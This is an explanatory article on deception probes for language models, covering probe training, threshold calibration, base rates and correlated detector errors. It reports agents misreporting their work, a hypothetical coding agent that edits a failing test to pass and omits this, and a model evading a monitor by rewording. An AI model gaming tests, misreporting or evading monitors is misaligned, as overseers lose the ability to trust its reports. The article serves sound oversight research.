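# Corroborating a Single White-Box Deception Alarm Before Acting on It

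## What a deception probe reads and what can set it off

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to estimate whether the model is deceiving someone. It is a white-box method because it uses the model's internal computation, whereas a black-box method uses only the input and output text. A score above a preset threshold raises an alarm. An alarm alone is weak evidence of deception because many honest states of the model also raise the score, so whoever receives it has to work out the cause before doing anything with serious consequences.

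The need for such detectors has grown with agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as email or a code editor. The person who delegates the task usually sees only a closing report. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran nine models through simulated everyday tasks and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

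In that case, the execution record shows that the report is false. But a model with a hidden goal can deny having it, and the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts the denial. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI's deception team (2026), argues that internal computation can help here. A model might learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only where nobody will catch it, it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is concealing, and a classifier could find that representation. The team also grants that a probe can pick out the wrong representation and then fail on new material.

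### From activations to an alarm

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model that many probe studies use, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a reply of 100 tokens leaves some 65 million numbers behind. A linear probe reduces one vector *h* to one score:

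score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the score measures how far *h* lies along it.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find *w*, following a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. The researchers start with about 200 simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They give the model each fact twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) that reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and once after the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, so the recording stops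 at about "The blue whale is the", before the text commits to "largest" or "smallest". Since the words are identical in both cases, any difference in the activations must come from the prompt. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a two-way classifier, then finds the *w* and *b* that best predict which prompt was present. The final score for a new reply is the average over its tokens.

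Setting the threshold is the last step. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, run each probe on replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and set the threshold so that 1% of those replies raise an alarm. This step is easy to get wrong. They found a discrepancy in the calibration code released with the 2025 probe, and correcting it cut the true positive rate (the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm) from at least 96% to 73.2%. Even a well-placed threshold fixes the false positive rate (the share of honest cases that raise an alarm) only for requests like Alpaca's. An agent's report at the end of a long and difficult job is a different kind of text with its own false positive rate, and that rate largely determines how strongly a single alarm indicates deception.

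Averaging token scores can also hide one deceptive passage in a long honest reply, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the highest token score instead, but then a single odd token can raise an alarm.

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by training 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the rule for choosing tokens. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer for 2.7%. But they tried only three layers of Gemma, and on some lies the layer matters a great deal. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in which Llama 3.3 70B falsely denies knowing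 the answers to hazardous questions. On that set, a probe of the instructed kind at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers above lies, while a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked them well.

### What the training examples teach

A deception probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and concluded that they differed most in their training data. Three kinds of training data are common.

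The blue-whale recipe is of the first kind, which contrasts instructed honesty with instructed dishonesty. It is easy to run and keeps the wording fixed, but the system prompt alone reveals the label. The probe may therefore learn to recognise an instruction to deceive, or the mood such an instruction sets, even when nobody is misled.

Role-played training text supplies the missing motive by putting a character in a simple scenario with a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive another party. The probe learns to predict which the model did. This is closer to deception with a purpose, although the purpose belongs to a fictional character.

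A probe can be applied later, when the model answers a follow-up question. Cooney and colleagues instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down, and ask it which country a famous city is in. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They then ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and discard honest runs in which it falsely confesses. They train the probe only on the activations at the "yes" or "no" token. The idea is that a direct question may make a lie easier to detect in the activations, and the answer is always in a predictable position.

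Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take the follow-up method much further, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material. In the synthetic transcripts, which make up most of the set, they add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after both honest and dishonest replies, and supply both a true and a false answer to it. An earlier lie therefore no longer indicates whether the final answer is honest. They also go beyond the single-layer linear probe. Their largest probe is a small transformer (the architecture language models use) that combines six layers and many tokens. This removes some limits of a single direction, but the probe still depends on its examples, and only 5.5% of those contain the written reasoning that current agents produce before they act.

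### Strategic deception and its neighbours

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes plain error and also hallucination, where a model makes up a detail without knowing it is false.

A known falsehood, which the model asserts while believing it to be false, is closer to deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this target to avoid having to establish intent. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result; if the model asserts it as soon as the researchers remove a pressure to deny it; or if the model has learned a body of training text so well that it must have absorbed the statement. All such tests rely on a practical notion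 of belief that Smith and colleagues spell out, in which a model has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps to predict what the model does.

Known falsehood and strategic deception overlap, but they are not the same. An actor knowingly speaks false lines without deceiving anyone, and an agent can mislead with true sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore use three separate labels. Falsification is making a claim that the record contradicts, concealment is leaving out a material fact the agent already had, and equivocation is describing a known problem in evasive wording. A probe trained on falsehoods may find little to detect in concealment, because every sentence can be true.

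Smith and colleagues also borrow a scale of deception from animal research. In passive deception, the misleading signal is always present, as with a stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever the insect does. Conditioned deception responds to a cue. Their example is a model fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Complex or tactical deception, the only level that counts as strategic, aims to influence what the other party thinks. A poker player, for example, bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently if they believed something else about that opponent. To distinguish tactical from conditioned deception, researchers have to change what the model can infer about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

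Applying the scale to real transcripts is hard, and Smith and colleagues identify three labelling problems.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the lending decisions. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Either a plan to conceal or an unplanned habit of harsher wording would produce those summaries, and Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely.

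The flagged response may be role-play. Assistant models have been reluctant to deceive, so many test sets cast them as characters. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks whether its documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, and included stage directions describing its own rigid posture. This looks like fiction writing, but whether a model takes such a scene to be real needs separate testing.

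Or the prompt may have changed the model's belief. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini adopted that identity and was very hard to dissuade. A prompt that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This difference is evidence that Gemini was not merely obeying the system prompt. If its belief did change, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

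Not everyone would call that last case honest. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, because users see the same false content either way. By their standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even if the character is sincere. The same alarm can therefore be a hit under their definition and a false alarm under Smith and colleagues', so anyone following it up has to choose a definition first. Smith and colleagues' narrower definition is the one that applies to strategic deception.

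### One alarm on a coding agent

Suppose a company has a coding agent fix a rounding error in software that checks expense claims for fraud. The system prompt casts the agent as a star engineer whose builds never fail, and the user asks for a report in bullet points. In the first test run, 39 of 40 tests pass. The agent then changes the amount the failing test expects, and in the next run all 40 pass. A comment in the code describes that test as out of date. The agent reports in a single sentence, "I fixed the rounding error and all 40 tests pass." A linear probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty scores this sentence above its 1% threshold.

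The case is invented, but agents have behaved similarly in tests. One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested had to forward an email with a return label attached but could not read the attachment. It wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

In the invented case, the record shows that the report is literally true and omits the edit, but not why the edit was omitted. Six explanations are possible, and a follow-up test is useful to the extent that it distinguishes between them.

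1. Strategic deception: the agent left out the edit so that the user would believe the original tests had passed and accept the work.
2. A trained reflex: training rewarded runs that ended in passing tests and a confident closing line, and the agent now produces both whoever is reading. Smith and colleagues think that altering tests to make them pass is probably best explained at this lower level.
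3. Role-play: the sentence is what a star engineer with a perfect record would say, and the agent is supplying the character's line.
4. A belief changed by the prompt: the comment called the test out of date, the agent's behaviour is that of a system that takes this as true, and the edit seemed too routine to mention.
5. Text that is merely about deception: the files are full of forged receipts and false claims, and the probe responds to the topic. Gupta and colleagues had models recite or translate a deceptive line that someone else had supplied, and two published probes often raised alarms on such honest material.
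6. A spurious correlate, some feature that happened to accompany dishonesty in the training data: the user wanted bullet points and got a sentence. Von Klinski and colleagues set up sums in which the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, and nearly all the earlier probes rated the wrong answer as the more honest.

Wording can also be a spurious correlate. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-played characters who deny knowing things they know, and found that it flagged nearly every reply containing "I do not know", whether true or false. In their data, the same sentence was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. The two groups differed only in the model's knowledge, which is what a white-box detector is meant to detect.

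More than one explanation can be true at once. Fraud vocabulary and a missed formatting instruction could each raise the probe's score whether the report is honest or not, so finding either in the transcript makes the alarm weaker evidence of deception but doesn't clear the agent. Even if the agent edited the test by reflex, the company would still have a test that no longer checks what it was written to check, and an agent likely to do the same again.

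## How much one alarm should change the estimate

The probe's true and false positive rates partly determine how much the alarm on the coding agent should increase the company's belief that the agent was deceptive. The increase also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are deceptive. The base rate depends on the agents and their work, not on the probe.

Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an alarm is if the case is deceptive than if it is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

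odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio. That ratio has to be estimated from cases that have already raised an alarm, because those are the only cases anyone follows up.

### A worked example

Apollo Research's 2025 probe is a useful example because another group has checked its rates. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the published true positive rate of at least 96%, at a 1% false positive rate, only by copying the released code where it appears to depart from the published method. That method gives each response one average score, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the score that 1% of *tokens* exceed. Longer responses therefore have more influence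 on the threshold, and a short response with a high average has almost none.

Setting the threshold on whole responses lowered the true positive rate on the test set of role-played deception to 73.2%. The probe's scores had not changed, so the corrected threshold must be higher than the old one, and the old one must have raised alarms on more than 1% of the honest responses.

If the probe flags 73.2% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 73.2. Assume that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive and that the probe scores a million responses. It will flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive responses and about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest ones, so an alarm has about a 0.7% chance of being correct. The alarm raises the odds of deception from 1:9,999 to about 1:137, which is a large change but still leaves deception very unlikely.

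Getting from there to 90% requires a further likelihood ratio of about 1,230. Even a follow-up test that came out positive in every deceptive case would have to come out positive in no more than 1 in 1,230 of the honest cases that had set off the probe, and whatever fooled the probe in those cases may fool the test too. (Whether 90% is the right bar depends on what a wrong action would cost.) The same calculation at other base rates gives:

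| Assumed base rate | True alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Chance that an alarm is true | Further likelihood ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,320 | 9,900 | 42.5% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 732 | 9,990 | 6.8% | 123 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% | 1,230 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 12,300 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a probe that caught every deceptive response would raise the chance that a flagged response is deceptive only from 0.7% to 1.0%, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100 at a 1% false positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 73.2% of deceptive responses would raise that chance to 6.8%. But the only way to cut the false positive rate with the same probe is to raise the threshold, and the probe would then catch fewer deceptive responses.

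The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a response is honest. The probe raises no alarm on 26.8% of deceptive responses and 99% of honest ones, so the absence of an alarm divides the odds of deception by about 3.7.

### The base rate is unknown

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to a deployed agent. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much the answer could vary by model. Their automated judge found misleading reports in 114 of the 459 Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on which it reached a verdict, and in none of the 472 such runs by Claude Opus 5. Neither result is a base rate for ordinary work, because the benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure and the judge assessed only what the reports said, not intent.

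Finding no misleading runs in a batch of 472 also leaves the base rate uncertain. If 1 run in 1,000 were misleading, a batch that size would contain none about 62% of the time, and at 1 in 10,000 it would contain none about 95% of the time. The result therefore does little to distinguish the two rates, even though the odds that a flagged run is misleading would be about ten times higher at the first rate than at the second.

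Builders of other detectors have the same problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against faked media, recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are true) over a plausible range of base rates. In one example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, its precision is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence can wrongly stop only about 0.1% of harmless interactions to keep roughly the same precision.

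The paper also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up more of the traffic. A company could similarly score only the closing reports of runs in which the agent edited a test. The base rate of deception would probably be higher in those reports. The false positive rate might be higher too, and the company would have to remeasure it on them.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

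Developers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, which is very high for many deception probes. AUROC is a poor guide to the value of an alarm because it does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same in every row of the table above. It also averages over thresholds that no monitor would use.

The second problem is that a detector can have a high AUROC and still fail at the low false positive rate a monitor needs. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold falls from strict to lax. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate uses only the first hundredth of the graph's width. A detector that caught nothing up to that point and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99, but every alarm it raised at the 1% threshold would be false.

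Zhang and colleagues trained a falsification probe that reached an AUROC of 0.979 on real Gemini runs, 37 with a false claim in the report and 295 without. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 7 of the 37, or 18.9%. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Because Gemini's activations are not public, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. A probe inside Gemini might do better or worse. Either way, these results show that a high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate when few false positives are allowed.

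Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC can select the worse alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) took a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request and retrained it to focus on false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original. The experiment therefore shows only that AUROC and performance at a chosen threshold can move in opposite directions.

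A probe with a high AUROC can also give a useful alarm. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on their large collection of falsehoods reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, where researchers instruct an agent to pursue a hidden side task alongside its ordinary work. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one of these probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a language model reading the transcript did. This is the best recent evidence that probes can work at strict thresholds. But the team set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to report the result, so the 1% rate is guaranteed on those steps and might not hold on new tasks. They also say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

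### Many chances to alarm in one task

A false positive rate can be measured per step, per turn or per trajectory (the complete run), and a probe has many chances to raise a false alarm during one run. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored every step. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of neutral turns raised an alarm, but counted a deception as caught if any token in the whole trajectory scored above it. The likelihood ratio for a trajectory is therefore their 18.9% detection rate divided by the share of honest trajectories that raise at least one alarm. Dividing by 1% would give 19, which is wrong because the 1% is a rate per turn.

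Gao gives the standard formula. If each of *n* chances raises a false alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each chance has a 5% probability of a false alarm and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over 5 chances, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. Real chances are seldom independent, since an odd system prompt can raise the score on every turn of a run. Without assuming independence, we know only that for *n* chances, each with false-alarm probability *p*, the probability of at least one lies between *p*, where the false alarms always occur together, and *np* (or 1, if that is smaller), where they never do.

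Trajectories in AgentDecept averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 14.9% of honest 16-turn trajectories would raise at least one, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3. The ratio would be 19 if false alarms always clustered in the same few trajectories, and 1.2 if no two ever fell in the same trajectory. The published figures are therefore consistent with either a fairly informative alarm or an almost worthless one. The 18.9% catch rate may also overstate how often the alarm detects deception, because it counts false alarms on the innocent turns of deceptive trajectories as catches.

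The remedy is to take the highest score in each honest trajectory and set the threshold on those maxima. If the threshold is the highest maximum among *m* honest trajectories, the probability that more than 5% of future honest trajectories will exceed it is 0.95^*m*. This first drops below 5% at *m* = 59, so certifying a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent honest cases. A 1% rate takes 299. Ten attempts at one task count as one case. In one of Gao's tests, of an agent using a web application, only 23 independent honest cases were available. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and Gao did not present the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

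Having enough honest cases doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In another test, Gao monitored an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B just after it had read a tool result containing planted instructions, and tried to predict whether the agent would follow them. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor ranked the attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. Gao labels the result insufficiently supported because the test required at least 40 such cases, a minimum set in advance, but a shortage of two cases is unlikely to explain missing all 38. The monitor was also predicting obedience to an attacker, which is different from deception.

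In the same test, two other monitors had thresholds set to give false alarms in 10% of the cases, but gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, an excess at least as large as the smaller one would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. More likely, the test cases were of a different kind from the calibration cases.

### Honest cases that resemble deception

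Cooney and colleagues usually set their 1% thresholds on Alpaca replies, few of which contain forged receipts, a role to play or a failed test. Honest replies that do contain such things are hard negatives. Because they are rare in a sample of ordinary chat, a probe can raise alarms on many of them while its alarm rate on the whole sample stays at 1%.

A probe can raise far more false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble its target than on ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures this difference for probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception. Its hard negatives were legitimate security questions, such as how a known breach in 2017 had worked. At a single threshold, a simple linear probe raised alarms on 1.05% of ordinary coding prompts and 11.41% of the hard negatives.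 The more elaborate probe selected for further study did so on 0.7% and 6.71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text, flagged 0.3% and 14.09%, so the problem can also affect monitors that don't use activations.

A deception probe may not have the same tenfold gap, but if the Apollo probe's false positive rate were 11.41% on reports like the coding agent's, and it still caught 73.2% of deceptive ones, the likelihood ratio would fall from 73.2 to 6.4. Deception may also be more common in such reports, which would make an alarm more likely to be correct. The base rate and both error rates therefore have to describe the same kind of case. Taking the false positive rate from chat and the base rate from agents under pressure would overstate the probability of deception after an alarm.

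The true positive rate has a similar weakness, because test sets consist largely of deception that researchers asked for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reported results separately for deception prompted by an added instruction and for spontaneous deception. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, its detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed deception from truthful answers, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. The 73.2% in the worked example comes from role-play and could fall just as far. Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe did about as well as guessing on models they had trained to hide something. When a detector is guessing, its true and false positive rates are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an alarm should not change the estimate.

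### The highest score out of millions

With 10,000 alarms per million responses, a team that can investigate only a few will naturally start with the highest scores. Suppose only 1 honest response in a million would score as high as the top one. The formula for repeated chances applies here too, with *n* now a million, and gives a 63% probability that at least one honest response scores that high. Because the team picked the highest of a million scores, it should expect one this extreme even if every response was honest.

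Bayes' rule still applies to a response picked from the top of a list. If the team knew how much more often deceptive responses reach that score than honest ones do, it could multiply the prior odds by that ratio as usual. But the team does not know this ratio. By the reasoning that gave 59 cases for a 5% rate, certifying a false positive rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million independent honest cases. The rate at which deceptive responses reach the score is no easier to estimate. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tested their falsification probe on only 37 runs with a false claim in the report.

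The highest-scoring responses are also likely to include an unusual mix of honest ones. If hard negatives made up 1% of traffic, they would account for about 10% of false alarms at the rates of the simple linear probe for cyberattacks, and a stricter threshold could increase that share. The coding agent's report could score high for innocent reasons, because it involves fraud files, a star-engineer role and missed bullet points. A fair test would compare its score with those of honest reports that share these features, which is not possible with a rate measured on everyday chat.

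## Why several detectors can make the same mistake

Suppose the company runs a second probe on the coding agent's report and it also raises an alarm. If the two probes gave false alarms on different honest cases, the company would be right to multiply the odds of deception by a second large likelihood ratio. But the missed bullet points or the fraud vocabulary may have set off both probes. The second alarm would then have been likely whether or not the agent deceived anyone, so it should barely change the odds.

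### How often two detectors raise false alarms together

Take two detectors that each raise an alarm on a share *a* of honest cases. If their false alarms are independent, both go off on *a*² of honest cases. The error correlation *r* measures how far the pair departs from this. It is the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms, calculated on honest cases only. The covariance of the alarms is the rate at which both go off minus *a*², and the variance of either alarm is *a*(1 − *a*). Since *r* is the covariance divided by the variance,

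rate at which both go off on honest cases = *a*² + *r* · *a*(1 − *a*)

If each detector falsely flags 1% of honest cases (*a* = 1%), both flag the same honest case 0.01% of the time when their false alarms are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and 0.31% of the time, about thirty times as often, when the correlation is 0.3.

The value of the second alarm depends on how often the second detector goes off on honest cases that the first has flagged. That rate is the joint rate divided by *a*, which is *a* + *r*(1 − *a*), or 30.7% at *r* = 0.3. If the second detector catches 80% of the deceptive cases that the first has flagged, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 30.7, or about 2.6. If the detectors' errors were independent, the ratio would be 80.

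| Error correlation *r* | Both go off, honest cases | Second goes off after the first, honest cases | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 6.0% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10.9% | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 30.7% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 50.5% | 1.6 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in a table of results, halves the value of the second alarm. Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem if *r* stays the same, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 0.8/*r* however small *a* becomes.

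In the earlier example, with 1 deceptive response in 10,000, the Apollo probe's alarm raised the probability of deception to 0.7%. An independent second alarm with a likelihood ratio of 80 would raise it to 37%. At *r* = 0.3, the second alarm would raise it to only 1.9%.

Some detectors do make nearly independent errors. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes three detectors of AI-generated images, run on 4,000 pictures. The false positive rate was 20.7% when an alarm from any one detector counted, 1.7% when two alarms were required, and zero when three were required. If the detectors had equal false positive rates and independent errors, requiring two alarms would have cut the rate from 20.7% to about 1.6%, which is close to the observed 1.7%. On a smaller set of images, requiring the two most dissimilar detectors to agree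 removed every false positive but caught only 7.5% of the AI images.

### A shared cause

Correlated false alarms often come from some feature of the cases. Suppose 1% of honest cases are role-play, and each detector raises an alarm on 80% of these but on only 0.2% of other honest cases. Within each group, assume the detectors' alarms are independent. The false positive rate of each detector is then

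0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.998%

and a developer would describe each as a 1% detector. Two of them go off together on

0.01 × 0.8² + 0.99 × 0.002² = 0.64%

of honest cases, and five on 0.33%. If all their false alarms were independent, two would go off together on 0.01% of honest cases and five on about 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose each detector catches 80% of deceptive cases, again independently. The first alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80, the second about 1.25, and each later alarm almost exactly 1, because two alarms rule out nearly all honest cases except role-play, and a third detector goes off on 80% of both role-play and deception. Together, the five alarms have a likelihood ratio of 100. If the detectors were also independent on honest cases, the ratio would be more than 3 billion. If 1 case in 10,000 is deceptive, the probability of deception after all five alarms is about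 1%.

The ceiling of 100 is 1 divided by the share of honest cases that are role-play, so adding detectors cannot raise it. Further alarms can even lower the odds of deception. If role-play set off each detector 90% of the time and deception only 80%, each alarm after the first two would multiply those odds by about 0.89.

Checking for the shared cause of false alarms can help far more than adding detectors. Reading the system prompt could show in a minute whether a case is role-play. If it is not, one alarm in this model has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.002, or 400, and two alarms have a ratio of 160,000, provided the detectors catch deception equally well in such cases. The coding agent's case is more complicated because it combines several innocent features and may have others that nobody has thought of.

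A single detector's false positive rate does not show whether it shares a cause of false alarms with other detectors. Suppose the innocent feature were more common but had a weaker effect, so that it was present in 10% of honest cases and set off each detector on 8% of those and 0.22% of the rest. Each detector would still have a false positive rate of 0.998%, but two would go off together on only 0.064% of honest cases, a tenth as many as before. In general, if a share *p* of honest cases has the feature and the feature raises each detector's alarm rate by *d*, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². A rare feature with a strong effect can therefore cause more joint false alarms than a common one with a weak effect.

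Medical researchers call this problem conditional dependence, which means two tests' results remain correlated among patients with the same disease status. For instance, a heavy parasite infection is easier to find both in a stool sample and with any other test that works better on severe cases. Pamela Vacek analysed the consequences in 1985. Researchers who assume independence may mistake the tests' shared errors for confirmation and overestimate the accuracy of both.

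A later study, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), simulated a hidden feature that affects two tests. The covariance was largest when the feature was simply present or absent and had a very strong effect on both tests, as role-play does in the model above. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the feature had a moderate effect. But that finding is about bias in research estimates, not about how to interpret two rare alarms. The milder feature above produces an error correlation of only 0.055 but cuts the likelihood ratio of the second alarm from 80 to 12.

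Separate development doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a voting step accepts the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 such versions failed independently. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

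One likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Using separate teams doesn't remove that difficulty, just as training two probes separately doesn't remove role-play from the cases they both score.

### Agreement on deceptive cases is harmless

Two detectors that catch the same deceptive cases do not weaken each other's alarms. In the first example, the second detector caught 80% of the deceptive cases that the first had flagged. If it caught all of them, the likelihood ratio of its alarm at *r* = 0.3 would rise from 2.6 to 3.3. But a second detector that catches only the deceptive cases the first one catches does not increase coverage.

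A correlation calculated on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases does not separate these effects. Suppose two detectors each have an 80% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are uncorrelated. On a test set that is half deceptive, their alarms will have a correlation of 0.65, only because both usually go off on deceptive cases and seldom on honest ones. In the role-play model, the correlation on honest cases alone is 0.64. The two correlations are almost equal, but the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80 for the first pair of detectors and 1.25 for the pair in the role-play model.

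*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that the average correlation between AI monitors in a group barely predicts the gain from combining them, because it adds together two components, one positively related to that gain and the other negatively.

The measured correlation between detectors also depends on which honest cases are used. The detectors in the model above have independent false alarms outside role-play, so a team that tested them on everyday chat without role-play would find no correlation and wrongly conclude that five alarms were overwhelming evidence. Similarly, two probes could look independent on the Alpaca replies that Cooney and colleagues used to set thresholds, yet still fail together on an agent's report.

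Even a representative sample may be too small. If two detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 1,000 honest cases has about a one in three chance of containing no joint false alarm. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence about whether a second alarm has a likelihood ratio of 7 or 80. Running the second detector only on honest cases that have already set off the first is a more direct test. As before, if it raises no alarms on 59 independent cases, its false positive rate on such cases can be bounded at 5%, and a detector that catches 80% of deception would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 16. But if the first detector has a 1% false positive rate, collecting 59 false alarms takes about 5,900 honest cases.

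### What a panel of detectors is worth

A team might average the detectors' scores instead of counting alarms. Averaging cancels random errors, but only the part that the detectors don't share. If *k* scores on honest cases each have variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

*v* · (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

An average of *m* independent scores would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of detectors:

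*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between scores, which can differ from the correlation between alarms at a strict threshold. At *r* = 0.3, five detectors are worth 2.3 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. The effective number stays below 1/*r*, or about 3.3, however many detectors the team adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even a much larger panel would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its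 best single model.

Agreement among all nine of Kohli's judges was much weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

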